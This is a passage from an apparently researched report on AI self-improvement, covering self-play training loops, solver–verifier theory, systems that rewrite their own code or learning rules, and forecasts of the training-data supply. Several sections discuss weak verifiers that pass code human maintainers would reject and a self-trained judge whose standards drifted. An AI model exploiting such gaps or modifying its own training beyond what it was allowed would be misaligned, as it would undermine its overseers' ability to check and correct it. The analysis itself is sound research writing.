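The proposer also had a weakness. According to Liu and colleagues, it tended to drift towards trivial problems such as f(*x*) = *x*, a program that returns its input unchanged. The reward should discourage this, because a task that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing. However, the system stores every valid task whether or not it earned a reward, and later shows stored tasks to the proposer as examples. That may keep trivial programs in circulation. (The one example that Zhao and colleagues supplied at the start was this same program, though they report that the loop can begin without it.)

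### What "zero data" leaves out

In these papers, "zero data" means that nobody supplied practice questions and answers. The loop still began with a pre-trained model, which had already learned from human text. The table suggests that this starting point mattered, because the same procedure raised the largest coder model's score by four times as many points as Llama's.

The Python interpreter was the other large input. Its outputs, like a proof checker's verdicts, are not outside data for a system that already has the interpreter's code. But a language model has learned Python's rules only imperfectly, and practice with the interpreter corrects the model's mistakes.

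Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use the word "self" just as loosely. Their survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models, provided that the loop runs automatically after setup. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to models that interpret images. The system writes code that draws its practice pictures, so the researchers don't have to collect any, but this means it practises on drawings. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without curated questions, though the agents still read text written by people. *LongZero* (October 2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts.

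### Voting instead of checking

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. They made two copies of a pre-trained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as the right one. If *p* is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

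1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The Challenger earns 1 for a question when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.6 when seven match, and nothing when all ten match. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven answers agreed. The Solver trains to give the most common answer to these, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop because all judgements come from the two copies.

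R-Zero nevertheless improved models' scores at first. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B had risen from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on general reasoning tests. (The gains in the paper's abstract do not match its tables.) Three other models improved by 2 to 5 points in mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero produced higher mathematics scores than Absolute Zero with all four models, though R-Zero trained them on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained them on code.

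Voting can find the right answer even when most of a model's attempts are wrong. Suppose the Solver reaches the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many numbers. The right answer will usually win the vote, and training on the result makes it more frequent. If half of all attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and training will reinforce it. The filter helps by removing questions on which the Solver's answers rarely agree, which are often ambiguous. Without the filter, Qwen3-4B's general score was 26.7, hardly better than before training.

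The improvement did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round and then declined. The 4-billion model improved for three rounds before declining, and the main results come from its peak in the third round. Larger models generally improved for longer. Huang and colleagues could identify the peak because they had tests with known answers. A system that relied on its own votes would not have detected the decline.

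Access to documents does not necessarily prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues report that *Dr. Zero*, whose agents could search, also peaked early.

### The gap between solving and judging

A model can often pick out a good answer more reliably than it can produce one, so it can improve by writing several answers, choosing the best and training on its choice. One explanation for the levelling-off is that there is less to gain as the model's ordinary answers approach the quality of the chosen ones. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea in equations.

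Let U_s be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, measured as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to that answer. Let U_v be its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several of its own. The solver–verifier gap is U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

dU_s/dt = −αE,  dU_v/dt = −βE,  E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

Here *t* is training time, and *k* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The solver improves faster than the judge, so α is larger than β. The solution approaches a limit exponentially.

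Suppose the solver's uncertainty, U_s, starts at 1.0 and the judge's, U_v, at 0.7, that α is three times β, and that b is zero. The solver's uncertainty then falls three times as fast as the judge's, and both approach 0.55. If the gap between them halves every round, U_s falls to 0.775, then 0.663, then 0.606, and more training brings it closer to 0.55 but never below it.

Under these equations, a solver that starts out worse can also end up better. If U_s starts at 1.2 instead and nothing else changes, the limit is 0.45. This seems unlikely to hold in general, and the model is best read as a description of curves that flatten out. It explained most of the variation over ten rounds of training, but many flattening curves would. Low uncertainty can also mean that the solver is confident in a wrong answer, though accuracy rose as well in these experiments.

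Sun and colleagues then asked what a limited supply of outside data would add. They replaced some of the answers the smaller model would have selected with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. According to the theory, the final result depends on the total number of these outside answers but hardly on the round in which they arrive. The researchers tested this by supplying them all in the first round, evenly across rounds, or all in the eighth. The percentages below are accuracy on the training problems. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school-level word problems.

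| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 73.4 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Own answers only | 45.1 | 88.5 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| Outside answers early | 46.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Outside answers throughout | 46.6 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 88.2 |
| Outside answers late | 45.8 | 88.9 | 51.3 | 87.2 |

On GSM8K, the outside answers did not clearly help, because the small models could already select answers about as good as DeepSeek's. On MATH, the outside answers helped both models. Sun and colleagues regard the differences due to timing as slight, but Llama scored 2.2 points higher when the answers were supplied early rather than late, and the average benefit of outside answers was only 3.4 points.

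A self-modifying AI could keep practising while slow experiments ran and add their results afterwards, if the timing of those results mattered little. DeepSeek's answers don't settle whether it does, because they concerned questions that the small models already had. An observation can also show that a system has been working on the wrong question, and then it is worth much more at the beginning.

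### Judges that drift and tests that miss faults

Sun and colleagues assume that a model's judgement never gets worse during training. But a judge that Li and colleagues trained on its own verdicts did get worse, and ended up rejecting nearly every reply. Its criticisms were plausible in each round, so somebody reading only the latest verdicts might not have noticed a problem. This evidence is thin, because Li and colleagues describe the episode in a single paragraph, as part of ongoing unpublished work, and give no figures.

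They recommend a judge that stays fixed while the model it judges changes, and point to software from Anthropic in which one agent builds an application and a separate, fixed agent evaluates it. A fixed judge's standards cannot drift, but it can make the same mistake every time. Li and colleagues argue that random errors in a training signal tend to cancel out, while systematic errors add up.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how closely a widely used verifier matches the human judgement it replaces. The verifier is the automatic software tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects decided whether they would accept solutions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.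 Since maintainers are not perfectly consistent, the researchers used their verdicts on human-written solutions as a baseline.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, puts the average gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions at 24 percentage points. It lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure at the main task among the reasons for rejection, so the maintainers were not objecting only to style.

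METR studied finished solutions, not training. But a solver trained on these tests would earn the same reward for code that a maintainer would reject as for code that a maintainer would accept, so further practice would not teach it the difference. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, and such a test may reject a different solution that works.

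### When the tasks stop teaching

Even a perfect verifier helps little if the solver has nothing left to learn from the tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero procedure on a small scale and estimated the tasks' epiplexity, meaning the structure that the solver could learn from them. The estimate fluctuated sharply from round to round, when it should have risen if self-play were sustaining its own improvement. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became less varied.

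A fall in estimated epiplexity does not always mean that learning has failed. In a separate comparison, larger solvers found more structure in the tasks up to a certain size and less beyond it. Liu and colleagues think that the largest solvers were memorizing. But in Finzi and colleagues' experiment with cellular automata, epiplexity dropped when a network probably discovered the underlying rule, which is the opposite of memorizing. Liu and colleagues accept that few researchers have validated the measure and that it cannot replace tests of accuracy.

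As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that the proposer and the verifier improve along with the solver, and that the model gain parameters or thinking time as the tasks get harder. They also propose that the model look for outside information, because everything in a sealed loop comes from the same pre-trained weights. The proposer might examine the solver's recent failures, search for documents on those subjects, and write tasks that require them. Liu and colleagues do not test this design, and they call it inherently difficult because the model has to recognize what it does not know and work out what to search for.

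*SPICE* (2025) already draws its tasks from documents. One model plays both roles. As Challenger, it reads a web page and writes a question about it, and as Reasoner, it sees only the question. Because the question comes from the page, the grading has a basis outside the model. Liu and colleagues cite *SPICE* in support of their view, but they think a fixed collection of documents will eventually become routine, and that the system should choose what to read based on its current weaknesses.

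Questions from documents are better for practising reasoning than for learning isolated facts. Suppose a page names a town's mayor and the Challenger asks for the name. If the Reasoner learns only from whether its answers are right, it has to guess the name before it can learn it. If each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, eight attempts will include a correct answer less than 1% of the time. Ordinary training on the page would teach the name much faster.

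### A minimum of starting examples

The same difficulty appears in mathematics, where no fact about the world is missing. A triangulation divides a shape into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. *Generating Special Triangulations with Transformers* (Arnal, Yip and colleagues, 2026) studies triangulations of four-dimensional shapes that physicists use in string theory. The valid ones must satisfy strict conditions and are very rare among the possible arrangements. The model had 120 million parameters and was trained only on examples of triangulations, so it could not draw on a large stock of human text.

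In the self-training experiment, the researchers gave the model at most five triangulations of each training shape. The model then generated candidates, the software package CYTools picked out the valid ones, and the model trained on the enlarged collection. The researchers repeated this until progress stalled. On new shapes, the self-trained models found up to 229% more distinct triangulations than models trained only on the starting examples.

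On the most complex shapes, the self-trained models still did worse than models that had started with much more data. Most of the shortfall came from a fraction of the shapes, on which self-training failed. Arnal and colleagues suspect that some geometries require a minimum number of starting examples.

This could happen because CYTools can recognize a valid triangulation but, in this loop, can only select from what the model produces. If the model produces a valid one once in a million attempts, 20,000 attempts have about a 2% chance of including one. Without one, the next round has nothing new to learn from. Near misses would not help, because the software only accepts or rejects. The missing examples are not strictly outside data, and CYTools can generate some by other methods, so more computation of a different kind could have given the model the examples it needed to start.

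### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If a verifier can reward only what a model already produces occasionally, reinforcement learning might only make existing abilities reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) defends this view for the methods then in use. It found that the base model could already produce the lines of reasoning that appeared after training, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to making full use of the base model's abilities.

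Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model would solve only A.

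*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for training with a curriculum, in which the choice or order of tasks helps the model towards harder ones. A curriculum might make a difference when the base model almost never solves the harder tasks. Suppose a proof has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the proof once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a verifier will hardly ever have a success to reward. Easier problems could train each step separately. Once the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof in 59% of attempts.

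Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Nobody would have found the proof by repeated sampling, although the model could in a sense produce it from the beginning, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The two sides can be compared fairly only at a stated number of attempts, which should be large enough to reveal rare abilities but small enough to be practical.

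AlphaZero learned to play strongly from random weights, so reinforcement learning does not inherently limit a system to what it could do at the start. In the triangulation experiment, self-training increased the number of different solutions that repeated sampling could find, which is also evidence against a general limit. The models kept the starting examples and trained on every new valid solution, which probably helped to preserve variety. Yue and colleagues' conclusion may therefore apply to a family of training methods, not to self-training in general, and a self-modifying AI could change its method.

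Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning. But the most capable system has no stronger model to learn from, as Zhao and colleagues note. If practice alone failed to extend its abilities, it would need to learn from human experts or experiments, or find a better way to practise.

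## Experiments in which a system changes its own learning procedure

In the self-play experiments, models wrote their own exercises and sometimes marked them, but researchers designed the procedure that used the marks to improve the model. Other researchers have let a system change parts of that procedure, so far mostly one at a time, such as the training text, the program around the model, or the learning rule.

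### A program that waits for proof

The idea is older than the experiments. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the goal and the environment. It looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

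u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

where u is the expected future reward. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may replace the proof searcher too. Keeping the present code includes the option of searching longer for something better, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls these rewrites globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms.

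Some proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile require almost no facts about the world. Suppose a rewrite takes a minute and doubles the speed of the proof search, and the machine has 1,000 hours left to run. A description of the hardware and the code is nearly enough to prove this rewrite worthwhile. But suppose the machine runs a factory, and the rewrite is a learning rule based on the assumption that similar temperatures give similar yields. Whether that rule reduces the data the machine needs depends on the factory, so a proof would require facts about the factory.

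The machine needs axioms about its environment. They can be weak, such as an assumption that inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or strong enough to predict every input. An instruction turns the current contents of memory, including inputs, into a statement that later proofs can use. A thermometer reading can then serve as a premise that the machine could not have derived. If the designers wrongly included an axiom that the thermometer never fails, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial.

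The requirement of proof also excludes many good changes. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some improvements because it cannot prove they are useful. Limits on time and memory exclude many more. The later systems all test changes instead of requiring proof.

### A model that writes its own training text

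In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues used a method called SEAL, in which a model writes the text for its own fine-tuning (further training after the main training). In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on this list, then had it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared the answers with reference answers.

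The model wrote five lists for each passage. The researchers kept the list whose copy scored best and trained the model to write more lists like it. After two rounds of 50 passages, they tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
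| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model therefore learned much more from the same passage with a better procedure. But it could not have learned that procedure from the passages alone, because selecting the lists depended on questions and reference answers from people.

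The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the training. The researchers changed one sentence to ask the original model to rewrite each passage in several ways instead of listing implications, and it reached 49.4% on single passages without any SEAL training. This was a larger gain than two rounds of self-improvement had produced with the original request. The two gains partly added up, since training with the new request raised the score to 55.6%.

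A second experiment let a model choose its training settings for puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose which ready-made variations of the examples to train on, such as rotations, and how fast and how long to train. It practised on 11 puzzles and then proposed five configurations for each of eight new ones. Before SEAL's training, 8 of the 40 configurations led to a correct answer, and afterwards 29 did. A configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles that such a configuration could solve. The model had learned to approach the results of a known configuration, and the experiment could not have revealed a better one.

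The step that turns text and settings into new weights stayed fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a model's edit to itself could in principle be any code, including code that collects data, but both studies limited the edits to training text and settings.

SEAL has two weaknesses that would matter for a system that kept learning from the world. As the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. SEAL also needs questions for every passage, so it cannot train on plain documents. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model might write the questions while it can still see the passage, much as *SPICE* does, but they did not test this.

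### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. A tool for running tests might help one model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine consists of coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and have few descendants. The agent examines the record of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts the tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it did worse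 than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so it mattered that improved agents made the later changes. In another run, without the archive, a bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best agent in the successful run had scored worse than their parents.

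The system's feedback came from a limited number of programming tasks and tests that people had written. On Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages, the researchers usually scored agents on 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of these, compared with 14.0% for the original agent. On the full benchmark, the scores were 30.7% and 14.2%, so the gain was nearly a third smaller. Chance could easily explain the difference. An agent that can solve 30.7% of such tasks will solve at least 19 out of 50 about one time in six, and the researchers were choosing the best of many agents. Wang and colleagues, who proved that self-modification can destroy a guarantee of learning, warn of the same danger in any system that selects its own changes on limited evidence.

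The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the agent code around a fixed model, not how the model learns from data. Zhang and colleagues say that such an agent could also rewrite its training code and train a new model, but they left this for future work because of the cost.

Successors have mostly changed how the search proceeds. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by evaluating each agent together with its descendants, a group called a clade. That could favour an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, so it needs no separate period of evolution.

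### A learning rule discovered by machine

A reinforcement learning rule specifies what an agent predicts, such as the reward it can expect from its present position, and how the agent changes when a prediction is wrong. Researchers have traditionally designed such rules by hand. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a method for finding both parts of the rule automatically. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Oh and Farquhar, extended this work in a 2025 *Nature* paper.

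The method has two loops. In the inner loop, agents play games and learn from them using the current learning rule. In the outer loop, a second procedure adjusts the rule so that agents using it earn more reward. The finished rule can train new agents that have never played anything. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents do not redesign themselves. People designed the outer loop.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Since the search had used these same games, the rule's success on unfamiliar ones is more important, including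 ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, the survival game Crafter, and the dungeon game NetHack. A second search with a larger and more varied set of environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

The number and variety of environments both increased, so the comparison between the two rules does not show which made the difference. It is also hard to judge whether another method would have found a better rule from the same games. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers had hardly compared the available methods.

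Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page suggests that automated methods may come to lead the design of such rules, because they can make good use of more data and computing power. The data here are records of play in simulated games, which a computer can produce as needed, but people wrote the games and chose which to include.

### Rewriting the instructions for making changes

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (September 2026), Yu, Gong and colleagues went a step further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting their system, HADA, edit its instructions for making changes. They credit an earlier 2026 system, Hyperagents, with making the procedure for self-modification editable.

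HADA rewrites optimizers, programs that search for the input that minimizes a function by trying inputs and using the results. The starting optimizer kept a collection of candidate inputs and combined them to make new ones, while a small neural network learned to adjust two of the optimizer's settings. One AI agent rewrote the optimizer, the network and the code that trains the network. A second agent rewrote the first agent's instructions and its own. Both agents used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which stayed the same.

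A program scored each new version by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − lowest possible value)

An optimizer that starts at 100 and reaches 4, when the lowest possible value is 0, scores 0.96. Over 100 steps, HADA produced an optimizer that scored 0.967 on average, compared with 0.883 for the starting version and 0.894 for the best existing method. The largest jump came at step 63. The second agent had changed its own instructions to inspect earlier changes systematically and look for truly new designs. It then told the first agent to combine different kinds of optimizer.

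Yu and colleagues describe the result as a 121.7% improvement over the best existing method. This figure compares how far each method scored above the weakest one, which scored 0.834. HADA's lead was 0.133 and the best existing method's was 0.060. HADA's score itself was 8% higher than the best existing method's.

The final test was also less independent than it looks. The 16 test functions were separate from those that trained the neural network, but Yu and colleagues appear to have used test scores to guide the search as well. If so, HADA had many chances to find code that suited those functions. The researchers also tried the finished optimizer, without further training, on three altered versions of the functions and on planning routes for drones, which are better tests of whether the improvement is general. They conclude that the optimizer does not overfit easily.

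### Five designs side by side

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Outside data or feedback | Improvement | Effect of reducing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its software | Hardware | Axioms and observations | None measured, as it is a theoretical design | Weaker axioms leave fewer provable changes |
| SEAL | Fine-tuning text and settings | Procedure for updating the weights | Passages, questions and reference answers | Recall of a passage, 33.5% to 47.0% | 39.7% without practice on graded questions |
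| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Language model and archive rules | Programming tasks and tests by people | SWE-bench, 20.0% to 50.0% | With Python tasks only, lower scores in other languages |
| Disco57 and Disco103 | Reinforcement learning rule | Outer search | Scores in simulated games | Better play than with rules designed by hand | Fewer and less varied environments gave a weaker rule |
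| HADA | Optimizer code and its own instructions | Language model and test functions | Scores on functions chosen by people | Average score, 0.883 to 0.967 | Not tested |

Nobody has yet run the cleanest experiment, which would have one system redesign its learning rule several times, with less outside data each time. The results for SEAL come closest. Removing the practice with graded questions cut its gain over training on the passage alone by about half, and without the passage there was little sign of new knowledge.

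Strictly speaking, HADA and the Disco rules needed almost no outside data, because their feedback came from running code that the researchers already had. Both are evidence that a learning procedure can improve a great deal by computation alone if someone first supplies a good set of problems.

### What the systems had to wait for

The searches were slow because they needed a lot of computing. To judge each list of implications, SEAL has to train and test a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round required 750 such trials and took about six hours on two high-end chips. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues expect further progress to require better reasoning and better use of computing power, and they do not mention a shortage of programming tasks.

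All the passages, tasks and games were on the computer before the search began, so these systems never had to wait for an observation. In a drug laboratory, trying a new learning rule might require new experiments, and 750 trials would take far longer than six hours.

A system could also speed up its training code without changing what the code computes. If a training run takes 30 days, code that is ten times faster finishes it in three, using the same data and producing the same model. But researchers or an AI could then test ten times as many learning rules in the same period, and might find one that needs less data.

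### How well the improvements transfer

Davidson's case for a short delay relies partly on the claim that learning rules transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. Disco57 is the best evidence for this claim. A network trained to play Atari games would be almost useless in NetHack, where the screen shows text symbols and many commands have no Atari equivalent. The rule that trained such a network worked well in NetHack, but the new agents still had to learn the game by playing it.

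The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are more mixed. It improves agent code, not a learning rule in the narrow sense, but Zhang and colleagues tested the improved code in several new settings.

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
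| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The code worked very well with a newer model from the same company, and less well with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent that evolved there. Zhang and colleagues regard both results as evidence of general skill, but the second is weak evidence. Part of the difference may come from the language models, since the researchers normally used o3-mini for Polyglot and Claude for SWE-bench.

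HADA's optimizer needed further work when the type of problem changed more. For problems with constraints and problems with several goals, Yu and colleagues ran the search again from their best optimizer, using feedback from the new problems. The results were better than those of specialized methods. But they did not compare this with a new search from the simple starting version, so it is unclear how much the earlier search contributed.

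The experiments support the claim for video games and partly support it for programming and optimization. A computer can score an attempt quickly in all of these fields. None of the systems had to apply its learning procedure in a field with slow, expensive or unreliable feedback, and a rule that evolved over billions of quickly scored attempts might work poorly in a field that allows only a few hundred.

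### How varied the problems need to be

The other claim is that finding a good learning rule requires varied problems. Baxter's theory gives a reason to expect this, because the reduction in data it predicts applies only to new tasks from the same source as the old ones. The success of Disco103 is consistent with the claim, as are the results of a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks. This version did slightly better in Python than the version that evolved on all the languages, and worse in the others, though it still did far better than the original agent in languages it had not encountered.

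The difficulty of the problems an agent practises on may matter as much as their variety. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench, which contains only Python tasks, did well in Polyglot's many languages, while the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained little on SWE-bench. The number of languages does not explain this difference, but the size of the tasks might. SWE-bench tasks can require changes to several files in a large project, whereas a Polyglot task mostly involves writing a single file. Tools for finding and editing code in a large project would also help with a small one, but an agent that practised on small tasks would gain little from developing them.

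The variety needed also depends on how much the system may change. Eleven ARC puzzles were enough for SEAL because it had few settings to choose. Four yes-or-no choices about the examples and two options for the loss made 32 combinations, and SEAL also chose a learning rate and a number of training passes. A few puzzles can rule out most of the bad combinations. A system that may write any program has vastly more options, so it needs many more problems to tell a good learning rule from a lucky one.

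## Industry records: the data supply and the sources of recent gains

Unlike the builders of the experimental systems, companies that train the largest language models have had to keep finding more data, mostly on the public web, and many researchers expected that supply to run short this decade. The companies' response is the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether AI can keep improving when a source of outside data stops growing. The test is messy because the companies seldom disclose what they train on, so the evidence is mostly estimates, interviews and a few small experiments.

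### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock of useful public text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, allowing for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion. They then judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. They also counted training on the same good text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition is equivalent to tripling it, the result is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 306 trillion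 tokens.

To forecast demand, they used a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the best results for a given amount of computation come from about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the total number of operations and D the number of tokens, then

D = √(20C/6)

so a hundred times as much computation calls for ten times as much text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size in 2028 and gave an 80% chance that developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

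The date depends heavily on how much companies "overtrain" small models, which means training them on more text than is optimal under the rule. Companies often do this because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 multiplies the text needed by √5 and moves the forecast to 2027, while a factor of 100 moves it to 2025.

In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because it estimated the stock at only about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm. The group's estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years, mainly because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text.

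### The forecast in 2026

The 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens still seems to be standard. In 2026 the blogger willdepue gave the same figure in *A Stargate for Data* and warned that developers would soon reach the limit. It is hard to establish whether they have already reached it.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the rule above, a run of that size needs 41 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the stock. If the developer overtrained by a factor of 100, it would need 410 trillion, more than the stock. Some of the computation in a recent run goes to reinforcement learning, which uses little web text. People outside the companies don't have the actual figures, so they can't say how much of the stock a leading model uses.

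*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic, projecting that human text will cover only about 10% of what the next generation of models needs. The paper assumes that the next generation will need 100 times the computation and 10 times the text, so the 10% figure follows only if today's models already use nearly all the human text there is. If they use 41 trillion tokens and the stock is 300 trillion, the next generation would need 410 trillion, and the stock would cover about 73% of that.

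Demand may also have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed, for reasons unrelated to text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers paused the rapid growth of pre-training partly because they ran out of chips and partly because they found cheaper ways to improve performance. A run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimate for Grok 4, would occupy at least 200,000 chips.

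Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off. Using private messages and social media posts would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and would violate their writers' privacy. Hiring people to write more would be too expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

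### What developers buy instead

Companies therefore buy much smaller amounts of data, chosen to supply what the web lacks, and much of it is expert demonstrations. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury has paid former investment bankers to build financial models while producing training examples, which would show the steps that finished spreadsheets leave out. Scale AI, a data supplier, has moved from casual online workers to professionally qualified experts. Developers also collect step-by-step records of people using websites and office software. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, says plain recordings of experts at work are less useful so far because they are too unstructured for current training methods.

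The other main purchase is reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. In one typical product, a replica of Airbnb, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer. A replica of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one, such as repairing a fault so that a set of tests passes. The interviews and trade reports gave these prices:

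| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract, per quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on external data and tens of billions on computing, according to Transformer. Scale AI alone had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if the environments themselves cost nothing.

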